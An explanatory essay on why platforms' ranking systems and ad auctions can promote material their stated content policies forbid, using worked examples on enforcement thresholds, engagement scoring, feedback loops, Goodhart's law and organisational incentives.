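# When a company's ranking and advertising optimizers contradict its stated content policies

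## How a platform's rules, ranking and advertising work together

Apple's App Store rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In its April 2026 investigation *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found that three searches in the store returned an ad for a "nudify" app as the top result. Such apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude or pornographic image. Apple sells and places those ads itself.

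Similar contradictions turn up on search engines, social media feeds, online marketplaces and AI assistants. The companies behind these products publish stated policies, which are rules on the content, products and behaviour they forbid. They also run optimizers, automated systems that select or produce whatever scores highest on a numerical target such as clicks, watch time or revenue. People write the policies in words, and software then has to apply them to an enormous number of items. The optimizers work from numbers that may have little to do with the policies.

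### From upload to candidate

Suppose a social network's stated policy forbids false medical claims, and a seller uploads a video there promoting a pill that supposedly cures diabetes. The seller also pays to run the video as an ad. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly documented most of the steps that follow.

The video first goes through an automated check. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, and a separate enforcement system that then decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. *Common Automation Models*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide for moderators, explains that platforms also compare new uploads with material they have already removed. If the pill video is a near-copy of one removed last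 week, matching can catch it at once.

Whether a company removes an item or bans an account depends on its enforcement threshold, the probability of a violation above which it acts. Suppose the model estimates a 90 percent chance that the pill video breaks the rule, and the threshold is 95 percent. The video stays up, even though nine out of ten such videos break the rule if the model's probabilities are accurate. A threshold below 90 percent would remove those nine but also the tenth, which might come from a diabetes clinic. Meta describes the same dilemma, saying that overly aggressive software removes millions of innocent posts and that overly cautious software misses violations.

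Companies move this threshold deliberately. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post before acting.

Harder cases go to human reviewers. Meta prioritizes these cases by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules, so a doubtful post that spreads slowly may wait. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", in which newer AI systems take over decisions once they have consistently beaten existing methods in tests. People still write the policies and decide high-risk cases, such as final appeals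 over disabled accounts.

If the pill video isn't removed, it joins the posts that the network could show. Scoring all of them for every user would take too much computing power, so the software narrows them down in stages. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026) explains that the main feed starts with posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, excluding those that Meta has flagged under its rules, and that a lightweight model then picks about 500. Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts, chooses from billions. Meta (2023) described several retrieval programs that each pull out hundreds of candidates, a fast model that reduces them to the best 100, and a slower, more precise model that scores those. One retrieval method looks for posts similar to the ones a person has liked, saved or shared. Engineers first remove sexual images and heavily reported posts from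 that history so that the method doesn't retrieve more like them.

### The ranking score

The slower model predicts how likely the user is to click on a post, like it or press "see less". These are forms of engagement, meaning measured user activity: clicks, viewing time, comments, shares, return visits. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, and the sum is the ranking score, the number that determines the order of the posts. Meta's version for Explore begins like this, with P for a predicted probability and W for a weight:

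score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less)

In a hypothetical example, a ranking system weights a click at 1, a like at 5 and "see less" at 20, and it ranks the pill video against a recipe.

| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup recipe | 10% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Diabetes pill | 30% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.33 |

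The pill video ranks higher, and no term in the formula refers to medical claims. The "see less" term counts users' annoyance against the video, but annoyance is a poor guide to whether a post breaks a rule, because someone who believes in the pill has no reason to press the button.

A company can apply its policy after scoring instead. Explore's last step can filter out or move down items that other models rate as potentially harmful. If this step halved the pill video's score, to 0.165, the soup would come first. Real formulas are also much longer than this one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranker as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments, including scores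 for item quality.

Outsiders rarely see a platform's ranking weights. Twitter published some in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, so any published list soon goes out of date. In August 2026 the company, now X, released its ranking code, its weights and the filters it uses for rule-violating content, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

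App store search uses other factors. Apple lists ratings, reviews, downloads, launch date, and how well an app's title, description and keywords match the search. A popular nudify app with the right keywords would do well on all of these.

### The ad auction

The paid copy of the video takes a different route. The advertiser chooses an action to pay for, such as a purchase, and names a bid. Meta's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for developers, explains that an advertiser who chooses app installs will have the ad delivered to people who are more likely to install the app. When a slot comes free, the system runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Instagram says that it awards the slot to the ad with the highest "total value score", and an older guide from Facebook shows how the pieces fit together:

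total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

The action rate is the probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants. Multiplying it by the bid turns a price per sale into an expected value per showing. "User value" is a quality term, which depends on things like people's reactions to the ad and their experience after clicking. Here is an invented auction with three ads:

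| Ad | Bid per sale | Action rate | Bid × rate | Quality term | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | $40 | 0.2% | $0.08 | +$0.02 | $0.10 |
| Running shoes | $10 | 1.5% | $0.15 | +$0.01 | $0.16 |
| Diabetes pill | $20 | 1.0% | $0.20 | −$0.03 | $0.17 |

The bank bids the most but comes last. The pill wins by a cent despite having the worst quality score. It would lose to the shoes only if its quality term fell below minus four cents. Instagram counts sensational language and hidden ads against an advertiser in the quality term, but a high bid or a persuasive ad can make up for a low score.

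Apple is stricter about relevance. It says it will not display an app that is irrelevant to the search, however much the developer bids. This rule does not stop a nudify app from bidding on the word "deepfake", because the app is relevant to that search.

AI assistants now also combine a rule with an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the company selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and that advertisers set a maximum bid and can pay for views or have a campaign optimized for clicks or conversions, such as purchases. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI's stated policy is to place them only near chats that are safe and appropriate.

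### What the software learns, and who approves changes

The platform logs what users do with each post or ad they see. Explore's engineers can retrain their models on such data every hour, and Instagram's ad models learn from views, feedback and purchases. The ranker learns from this audience behavior, while the models that detect violations learn largely from moderators' decisions, often at a different speed. If ten thousand people watch the pill video before a moderator reviews it, the ranker already has ten thousand examples of people watching a video like that.

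Engineers also keep changing the weights, models and filters. They usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, in which they give a random group of users the new version, leave another group with the old one, and compare the two on a set of metrics. These tests typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who distinguish them from three other places where a platform can set an objective. One is the company-wide goal, such as daily users, revenue or prevalence (the share of all views that go to violating items). Another is a team's goal over six to twelve months, measured against users who received none of the new features. The third is the ranking formula. "The platform maximizes engagement" can therefore refer to any of these four objectives, and a company may aim for low prevalence overall while one of its teams launches features because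 they raise clicks.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe Spotify's formal rule for launches in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. At least one "success metric" must improve by a statistically significant amount, and every "guardrail metric" must stay within a set margin of decline. Spotify also tests whether any monitored metric has worsened significantly and whether the experiment ran properly. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. The team uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, in case the music merely displaces podcasts, and also watches for an increase in app crashes.

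Whether a harmful change launches depends on which metrics are listed as guardrails. Suppose our social network tests a change that raises watch time by 1 percent and views of false medical claims by 5 percent. If those views are a guardrail with a margin of 2 percent, the change fails. If nobody has listed them, it launches, even though nobody decided to promote fake cures. Automated tuning has the same problem. Explore's engineers can give a search program a goal metric and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall, then let it find the best weights, but the program may choose weights that worsen a metric they forgot to include.

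The length of the test matters too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube demoted videos it had classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. If YouTube had judged the change on watch time after two weeks, it would probably have dropped it.

Platforms can also allow exceptions to their guardrails. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which AI agents propose ranking changes, write the code, run the A/B tests and return a verdict of keep, extend or discard. In three weeks the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. A change that severely damages a guardrail is blocked, but one that does moderate damage goes to an exception review, where it can still pass if its gain is large enough.

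### Four kinds of contradiction

People tend to say that a company "allows" or "promotes" prohibited material that appears on its platform. These are different accusations, and at least four situations can prompt them.

The simplest case is a violation that nobody detected. The model gave the pill video a low probability of breaking the rules, no user reported it, and it stayed among the permitted posts.

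A company may detect a violation and tolerate it. For example, a reviewer may confirm that a video breaks the rules, but the company leaves it up because the seller is an important customer. Critics raised a related concern about XCheck, a Meta programme that gave prominent accounts extra layers of review. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association, they worried that it delayed the removal of violating posts. Some violations fall between undetected and tolerated, such as a video that scores 90 percent when the threshold is 95 percent, or one that the company would have found if it had not stopped looking for that type of violation.

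A general-purpose ranker can also promote a post that breaks the rules. It treats the pill video like any other post, predicts many clicks and moves it up. This can happen whether or not the company has detected the violation. It is a separate failing from hosting the video, because the video reaches far more people than if the network only hosted it.

Finally, a company may enforce a rule on one surface but not on another. A surface is any place in a product where content appears, such as a feed, a list of search suggestions or an ad slot. In the Tech Transparency Project's tests, Apple's search box suggested nothing for the word "nudify", but searching for the word still led to nudify apps. (The missing suggestions look like a deliberate block, though the tests could not establish that.) Gaps like this are easy to create when different systems handle different content. Meta says that the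 system that orders Facebook's main feed does not handle the ads or suggested posts in it. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram uses more than 1,000 machine-learning models, each with its own product goals. A flag on the pill video therefore protects users only on surfaces whose software checks for it.

A screenshot of the pill video does not show whether the company missed it, tolerated it or pushed it up the feed. Finding out requires the model's score, the reviewer's decision or a comparison with a different ranking. Outsiders can spot uneven enforcement more easily, because anyone can look for the same item in two places.

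None of the four covers material that is legal and permitted but widely disliked, such as clickbait or the tabloid-style videos that YouTube chose to demote. Promoting such material contradicts no stated policy, and from here on "contradiction" refers only to things that a company's published rules forbid. Whether something counts therefore depends on how the rules are worded. Google Play's policy names apps that "claim to undress people", while Apple's covers overtly sexual material more generally, so an app that puts women's photographs into bikinis may break Google's rule without clearly breaking Apple's.

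## Technical explanations: why an optimizer favours prohibited material

The ranking formula and the ad auction can favour prohibited material even though neither contains a term for rule-breaking, and violations can be common even with a good filter. Five mechanisms can produce these results: selection after filtering, the appeal of content near the policy line, personalization loops, Goodhart's law, and adversaries who learn what passes review. A company's enforcement threshold and auction rules then determine how much of the remaining material it tolerates.

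### Selection after filtering

Suppose users upload 100,000 posts to a social network, and 1 percent of them, or 1,000 posts, break a rule. The filter catches 90 percent of the violations and makes no other mistakes. That leaves 100 violating posts among 99,100, or about 0.1 percent. If the ranker showed every post equally often, those posts would also take about 0.1 percent of views. If it gives them five times the average exposure, they take about 0.5 percent:

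prevalence ≈ violating share after filtering × relative exposure

If the violating posts that the filter missed got ten times the average exposure, they would take about 1 percent of views, the same share as with a neutral ranker and no filter. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at Facebook AI, therefore treats the number of times people see violating posts as a more meaningful measure than the number of such posts.

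A very selective ranker can produce fivefold exposure from a modest difference in appeal. Suppose predicted engagement follows a bell curve, and violating posts score one standard deviation higher on average than permitted ones. A violating post is then almost four times as likely as a permitted one to appear in a feed that shows the top 10 percent of posts, and about nine times as likely in a feed that shows only the top 1 percent.

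The arithmetic also assumes that the filter acts before anyone sees the post. A slower filter can eventually catch most violations and still fail to prevent most of the views. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on the neighborhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid an offensive comment only after a member had reported it, and views of such comments fell by 12 percent, probably because many people had already read them. In the second, software scored posts as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

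Relative exposure can also be less than one. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied videos potentially harmful to teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps. On average, these videos received 0.50 times as many likes as harmless ones on Douyin and 0.89 times as many on Kwai. Likes are only a rough guide to exposure, but a ranker that relied mainly on likes would have ranked these videos lower. Platforms can also recheck posts that become popular, as Halevy and colleagues describe, which limits the exposure of the most popular violating posts.

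### Engagement near the policy line

The best-known claim that people respond more strongly to such material comes from Mark Zuckerberg's November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. Zuckerberg wrote that, according to the company's research, people engage more on average as content approaches the limit of what the rules permit, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern held in almost every category. For example, photos with revealing clothing and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech both got more engagement.

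Zuckerberg argued that a stricter rule would not solve the problem, because the pattern seems to exist wherever the company draws the line. If Facebook banned revealing clothing, the next most suggestive photos would become the most engaging ones it permitted. He proposed that Facebook instead train software to detect "borderline" content and show it to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that creators would have no incentive to approach it. This demotion must be large enough to offset a borderline post's higher ranking score. If that score is three times an ordinary post's, the system must cut it by more than two-thirds to rank the borderline post lower.

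Macdonald and Vaughan object that being close to a limit is not an offense. A driver doing 49 kilometers per hour in a 50 zone has done nothing wrong, and borderline content is likewise permitted.

If engagement keeps rising beyond the line, posts that the filter misses will rank even higher than borderline ones, because the engagement model has no information about where the line is. The note does not establish whether engagement keeps rising there, because it covers only permitted content and includes no data.

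Some evidence from other companies supports this. Many of the platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organized had found that lower-quality posts tended to attract more engagement, especially in politics and health. The paper also explains why this is hard to establish from a ranked feed. If a feed selects posts on both quality and predicted engagement, a poor post needs higher predicted engagement to get in than a good one does. Poor quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all uploads.

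Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, gives more detailed evidence on the shape of the curve. Törnberg trained language models on posts from X, Bluesky and Mastodon to predict likes and shares from the text alone, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting, then compared the predictions with each post's toxicity, as scored from 0 to 1 by Google's Perspective tool. On X, predicted engagement rose until toxicity reached about 0.14 and then fell, and the most successful 1 percent of posts were less toxic than the typical post. On Bluesky, predicted engagement peaked near 0.31. Mastodon showed no such decline, but it had few highly toxic posts. Nextdoor's second trial hid posts that scored 0.70 or more on the same scale, well above the peaks on X and Bluesky.

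Among X posts without links, those with insults or attacks on people's identity got more shares, while those with personal stories or respectful language got more likes. A ranker that gives shares a high weight would therefore promote hostile posts more than one that relies on likes. Törnberg's results are correlations, however. X may already have been demoting its most toxic posts, so the fall after the peak may partly reflect moderation rather than people's tastes.

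In advertising, too, more offensive material may attract more clicks. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, cite a study of Yahoo's mobile ads in which the quarter of ads with the highest click rates also had the largest proportion of highly offensive ones. They argue that if annoying ads work better and a platform relies only on prohibitions, ads will tend to become as annoying as the rules permit.

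There is fairly good evidence that mildly provocative material gets extra engagement on some platforms, but much weaker evidence that material that clearly breaks a rule does. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) found that toxic posts in government-run influence campaigns drew more engagement on average than other posts, but the videos on Douyin and Kwai drew fewer likes. A scam or a nudify app may also attract clicks for reasons largely unrelated to provocation.

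### Personalization loops

A ranker can also promote prohibited material to people who have shown an interest in it, even if most users would ignore it. One click on a video about a miracle cure brings more such videos into the feed. The person then has more chances to click, and each click gives the system more evidence of interest.

Suppose 2 percent of a user's feed consists of miracle-cure videos. The user clicks on 30 percent of them and on 10 percent of everything else, and each day's feed matches the previous day's mix of clicks. Over the next four days, the share of miracle-cure videos rises to 6, 16, 36 and then 62 percent. The user's taste stays the same throughout, but the share grows because the system applies the threefold difference in click rates again each day.

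This example leaves out features of real feeds that slow feedback loops. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper, found that random exploration (showing people items unrelated to their history) and a steadily growing pool of items to recommend slow these loops down. More accurate prediction often speeds them up, so a better ranker may make the problem worse.

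Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested how quickly TikTok's feed responds. They created 30 new accounts, had each one search for either expressions of distress or mental health advice on the first day, and then had software scroll through 40 videos a day for a week. For accounts that watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, such videos rose to about 45 percent of the feed before leveling off. They still made up 11 to 13 percent of the feed for accounts that skipped them. Accounts that had searched for help and kept watching received more supportive material, but they still received potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

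Most of the mental health videos broke no obvious rule, so the audit mainly shows that the loop exists. Its software was only moderately accurate at identifying harmful videos. Every account had also searched for the topic, so there is no baseline for what an ordinary new account would see. Zhou and colleagues studied material closer to what is prohibited. After one of their simulated teenage accounts had merely browsed the comments under harmful videos, harmful recommendations rose by 50 percent within 24 hours. The result is striking but comes from a single account.

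Loops also make average prevalence misleading. If violating posts get 0.5 percent of all views, but all those views come from 2 percent of users, then a quarter of the posts those users see break the rules (assuming everyone views the same number of posts). Ads may also be unevenly distributed. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) followed 132 people for three months and found that older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ads, such as scams and clickbait. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22 percent of these ads, which suggests Facebook's delivery system was partly responsible, though not necessarily through a loop.

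A recommender can only recommend material that is still available. On two of Zhou and colleagues' simulated accounts, the share of harmful videos fell from 13–15 percent in July 2025 to about 3 percent in October, after a Chinese government crackdown in September. The study had no comparison group, but the drop suggests that stricter enforcement can outweigh personalization.

### Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of what it actually wants, such as satisfied users or long-term profit. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four versions of the law, following work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

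Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Suppose half of the variation in posts' click scores reflects how much people value them, and the other half reflects shock or idle curiosity. On average, a post that scores four points above the mean is then only two points better, and the other two points come from shock or curiosity, which the ranker has also selected for.

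In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in the normal range but fails at the extremes. A long viewing time usually means that someone is enjoying a video, but the very longest may mean that a distressed teenager can't stop watching videos about self-harm. *Embedded Agency* describes this version as especially worrying because a system's behavior can change sharply, with little warning, as the system optimizes harder. A ranker may work well on a few hundred posts from friends and then fail when it searches billions of posts from strangers.

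In causal Goodhart, a proxy correlates with the goal, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Good posts may attract many comments, but a post designed to start a quarrel will attract comments without being good. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the proxy deliberately. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can spend effort on quality or on tricks that raise engagement. In some cases, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality, and leaves users worse off than random recommendations would.

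El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Very large gaps make harm more likely if they are not too rare, because the top-ranked items may then be the ones that the proxy misjudges most.

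This can hurt companies as well as users. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) found that when a major news site published more polarizing content, readers spent more time there but bought no more subscriptions. Around an election, the same content reduced subscriptions and led more readers to cancel. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

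Engagement has some use as a proxy, however. Cunningham and colleagues also report that users consistently spend less time on a platform when it replaces engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. And Goodhart's law doesn't predict a shift towards prohibited material in particular, since a flawed proxy could just as easily fill a feed with trivial quizzes.

Measures of enforcement are proxies too. Zuckerberg reported in a 2018 note that, of the nudity Facebook took down, its software had identified 96 percent before users reported it. This figure leaves out any nudity that Facebook didn't remove, so a company could score 96 percent while overlooking most violations, as long as its users overlooked them as well.

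### Adversaries who learn what passes review

Many people who break a platform's rules do so by accident, but others do it to make money. Halevy and colleagues say that these people adjust their methods as they learn how a platform detects violations, so violations can become more prevalent in the days after a successful round of removals.

Even without any learning, a filter changes the mix of posts that remain. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 violating posts are plain and 100 are disguised. The filter catches 95 percent of the plain posts and 45 percent of the disguised ones, or 900 in total, so its catch rate is still 90 percent. But disguised posts, which were 10 percent of the original violations, are now 55 of the 100 survivors. If sellers copy the surviving posts, so that 55 percent of next month's violations are disguised, the same filter will catch only about 68 percent of all violations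 that month.

The Chinese data fit this pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that platforms often removed openly harmful videos within a month, while disguised ones were significantly more likely to stay online. The ranker can strengthen this effect by giving the remaining videos a large audience, which shows other sellers what to imitate.

Removal does deter some people. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) studied a Facebook system that scored comments, hid those above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the commenter. According to Grüning and Katsaros's summary, people whose comments were deleted became less likely to post similar ones, while hiding comments had no significant effect. A warning probably deters professional scammers less, and they also learn from it which version failed.

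### Deriving the enforcement threshold

Decision theory offers a standard way to set the enforcement threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting against what is more likely to be true. For example, a bank may rationally block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

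Let p be the probability that an advertiser is breaking the rules. Let C be the cost of banning an innocent advertiser, and H the cost that the company counts when it leaves a violator in place. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A ban then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × H. The company should ban when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

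The threshold therefore reveals the ratio of the two costs:

| Enforcement threshold | Implied ratio of C to H |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Meta's internal documents mention a 95 percent threshold for suspected scam advertisers, which implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a violator in place. This may reflect real concern for innocent businesses. In January 2025 Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025), which amounts to arguing for a higher C.

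A high threshold may also reflect a low H, the loss the company counts when it fails to ban a scammer. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the company $9,500 in lost business and appeals, and a scammer costs it $500 in refunds and complaints. The threshold is then 95 percent. If the company also counts the $10,000 that the scammer takes from users, H rises to $10,500 and the same formula gives a threshold of 47.5 percent.

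Poor calibration is another possible explanation. A model is well calibrated if 95 percent of the advertisers it scores at 95 percent are violators. If only 80 percent of them are, a company that bans at a score of 95 percent is banning at an actual probability of 80 percent, and the implied ratio falls from 19 to 4. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding its threshold by testing.

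Training data can also distort the scores. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of violators and innocent advertisers, then use it where only 1 percent of advertisers are violators. Without a correction, a score of 95 percent corresponds to a true probability of about 16 percent. A company with such a model would need a very high threshold to avoid banning mostly innocent advertisers. A model can also underestimate the probability of a violation, in which case a score of 95 percent would correspond to more than 19 violators for every innocent advertiser.

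Finally, the formula assumes only two options and leaves out milder ones, such as demotion or human review. A high threshold for bans is easier to defend if the company uses milder measures on accounts below it.

### A penalty in the ad auction

One such option is a penalty bid, which makes a suspected advertiser pay more to win an ad auction. Meta has used this kind of penalty, which a later section covers.

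The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. Suppose a seller of diabetes pills bids 20 cents to show an ad once and a shoe company bids 15. The pill seller wins and pays 15 cents. If the ad network suspects the seller and subtracts a 3-cent penalty from its bid, the seller's score is 17 cents. It still wins, but it pays the runner-up's score plus the penalty, or 18 cents. With a 6-cent penalty, the seller's score falls to 14 cents, so the shoe company wins and pays 14 cents.

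A penalty therefore raises the revenue from each suspect ad that still wins but reduces the number that win, so total revenue can rise or fall. Suppose suspects would win 100 auctions without a penalty, and the highest honest bid in each is 15 cents. Some of the suspects bid 25 cents and the rest bid 17. With a penalty of 5 cents, the high bidders still win and pay 20 cents. The others drop to a score of 12 and lose to honest advertisers, who pay 12 cents if no other honest bid is higher than that.

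| | No penalty | Penalty, 60 suspects bid high | Penalty, 20 suspects bid high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect ads shown | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Price per suspect ad | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Revenue from suspect ads | $15.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| Revenue from honest ads | $0 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| Total revenue | $15.00 | $16.80 | $13.60 |

The network earns more in the first penalty case and less in the second, although suspects win fewer auctions in both. The table leaves out auctions in which a suspect comes second. In those auctions, the penalty lowers the price the honest winner pays, which reduces revenue further.

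Stourm and Bax analyze a similar charge for annoying but permitted ads, equal to the future revenue the platform loses when an ad drives viewers away. In their example with ten bidders, the winner of an ordinary auction pays 5.57 but causes a later loss of 2.20, leaving the platform with 3.37. With the charge, a more pleasant ad wins. The platform receives only 3.75 at first but ends up with 3.84, because the ad slightly improves viewers' experience. A company that looked only at immediate revenue would reject the charge.

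These examples depend on the auction format. According to the trade publication PPC Land, search and retail advertising still use second-price auctions, but most other display and video advertising has moved to first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid. In a first-price auction, a suspected advertiser would have to raise its bid to overcome the penalty. Under either format, a penalty differs from a ban mainly because an advertiser who bids enough can still show the ad.

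## Organisational and economic explanations: why the firm lets it continue

A company can lower its enforcement threshold, add a term to its ranking formula or raise a penalty bid whenever it chooses. If its feed keeps promoting false cures for diabetes, either nobody who could act has noticed, or somebody has noticed and has not acted. Economists and sociologists have theories about both possibilities, most of them developed before social media and with schools, factories and town halls in mind.

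### Paying for what is easy to measure

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article about the "folly" of rewarding A while hoping for B. A university, for example, may hope for good teaching but promote its professors for their research. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) credits Kerr with showing that poor measurement distorts people's efforts even when employees and employers want the same thing. A social network would make the same mistake as the university if it banned false medical claims but promoted the engineers who raised watch time the most. This resembles Goodhart's law, except that the proxy distorts employees' work as well as software's output.

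Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so an inconsistent reward may be deliberate and sensible. If they are right, a mismatch between a network's rules and its bonuses doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into a mathematical model. An employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort, only a noisy measure of the results, x, and pays a fixed salary, β, plus a commission at rate α:

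pay = β + αx

The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing pay against the burden of the work. The employer chooses α, knowing how the employee will respond. In older models with only one task, the main drawback of a high commission was risk, because bad luck could cut the employee's pay and the employer had to compensate them for that. With two tasks, a commission also draws the employee's attention away from whatever the employer can't measure.

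Suppose an engineer can do ranking work, which raises watch time, or safety work, such as checking whether a new formula promotes false cures. The company measures watch time accurately but has no measure of safety work. The engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, divided in any way between the two, but finds each hour beyond 40 more tiring than the one before.

| Pay | Ranking work | Safety work |
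|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Salary plus $20 per hour of ranking work | 41 hours | 0 hours |
| Salary plus $100 per hour of ranking work | 45 hours | 0 hours |

On a plain salary, the engineer has no reason to refuse when a manager asks for 10 hours of safety work. With the bonus, moving an hour from safety to ranking earns the engineer $20 for no extra effort, so the engineer moves all 10 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing when the employee neglects the unmeasured task, the best contract has no commission, even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

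Few engineers are quite so indifferent. Many would do some safety work out of conscience, and a bonus would then displace only part of it. For that case, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula. If the measure is perfectly accurate, it comes down to

best commission rate = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours displaced by each extra measured hour. (If the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk, the best commission rate is closer to zero.) Suppose an hour of ranking work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of safety work. If the company values an hour of safety work at $40, the best rate is $80. If it values that hour at $120, the best rate is $40, and at $200 the company should pay no commission.

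Like H in the threshold formula, B₂ may leave out users' losses. A company may therefore set B₂ low and pay a large bonus, knowing what the bonus displaces. Another company may have an identical pay scheme because it never thought about displacement.

Evidence from other industries gives the model some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating. We can't tell from either case how large the effect is at a social network, where promotions and professional pride may matter more than commissions.

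One remedy under this model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone on flatter pay. A platform does something like this when it has a ranking team with a target for watch time and a separate safety team. If the company can't measure safety work, it can use rules instead of incentives, such as forbidding engineers to launch a ranking change until someone has checked it.

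Ethiraj and Levinthal object that dividing the tasks works only if each action affects a single goal. Their counterexample is an instructor who encourages class discussion, which may help students understand a problem but may also polarize the class. Similarly, a new ranking formula changes both watch time and views of false cures, so the company can't assign one effect to the ranking team and the other to the safety team. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, an article from the University of Texas McCombs School of Business, similarly recommends that firms combine their goals in one unit when a single activity creates both economic and social value, and use specialized units when the two come from separate activities. By that standard, a platform could reasonably put appeals in a separate department, but the people who design the ranking formula should also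 answer for what it promotes.

### Departments with separate goals

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March rejected the assumption made so far, that the company is a single employer with clear wishes. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's summary, Cyert and March argue that a firm consists of coalitions that want different things, such as higher sales, steadier production or larger profits, and that company goals emerge from bargaining among them. The firm never fully reconciles these goals. It leaves many decisions to departments that pursue their own goals, attends to conflicting goals at different times, and uses spare resources to keep the coalitions content.

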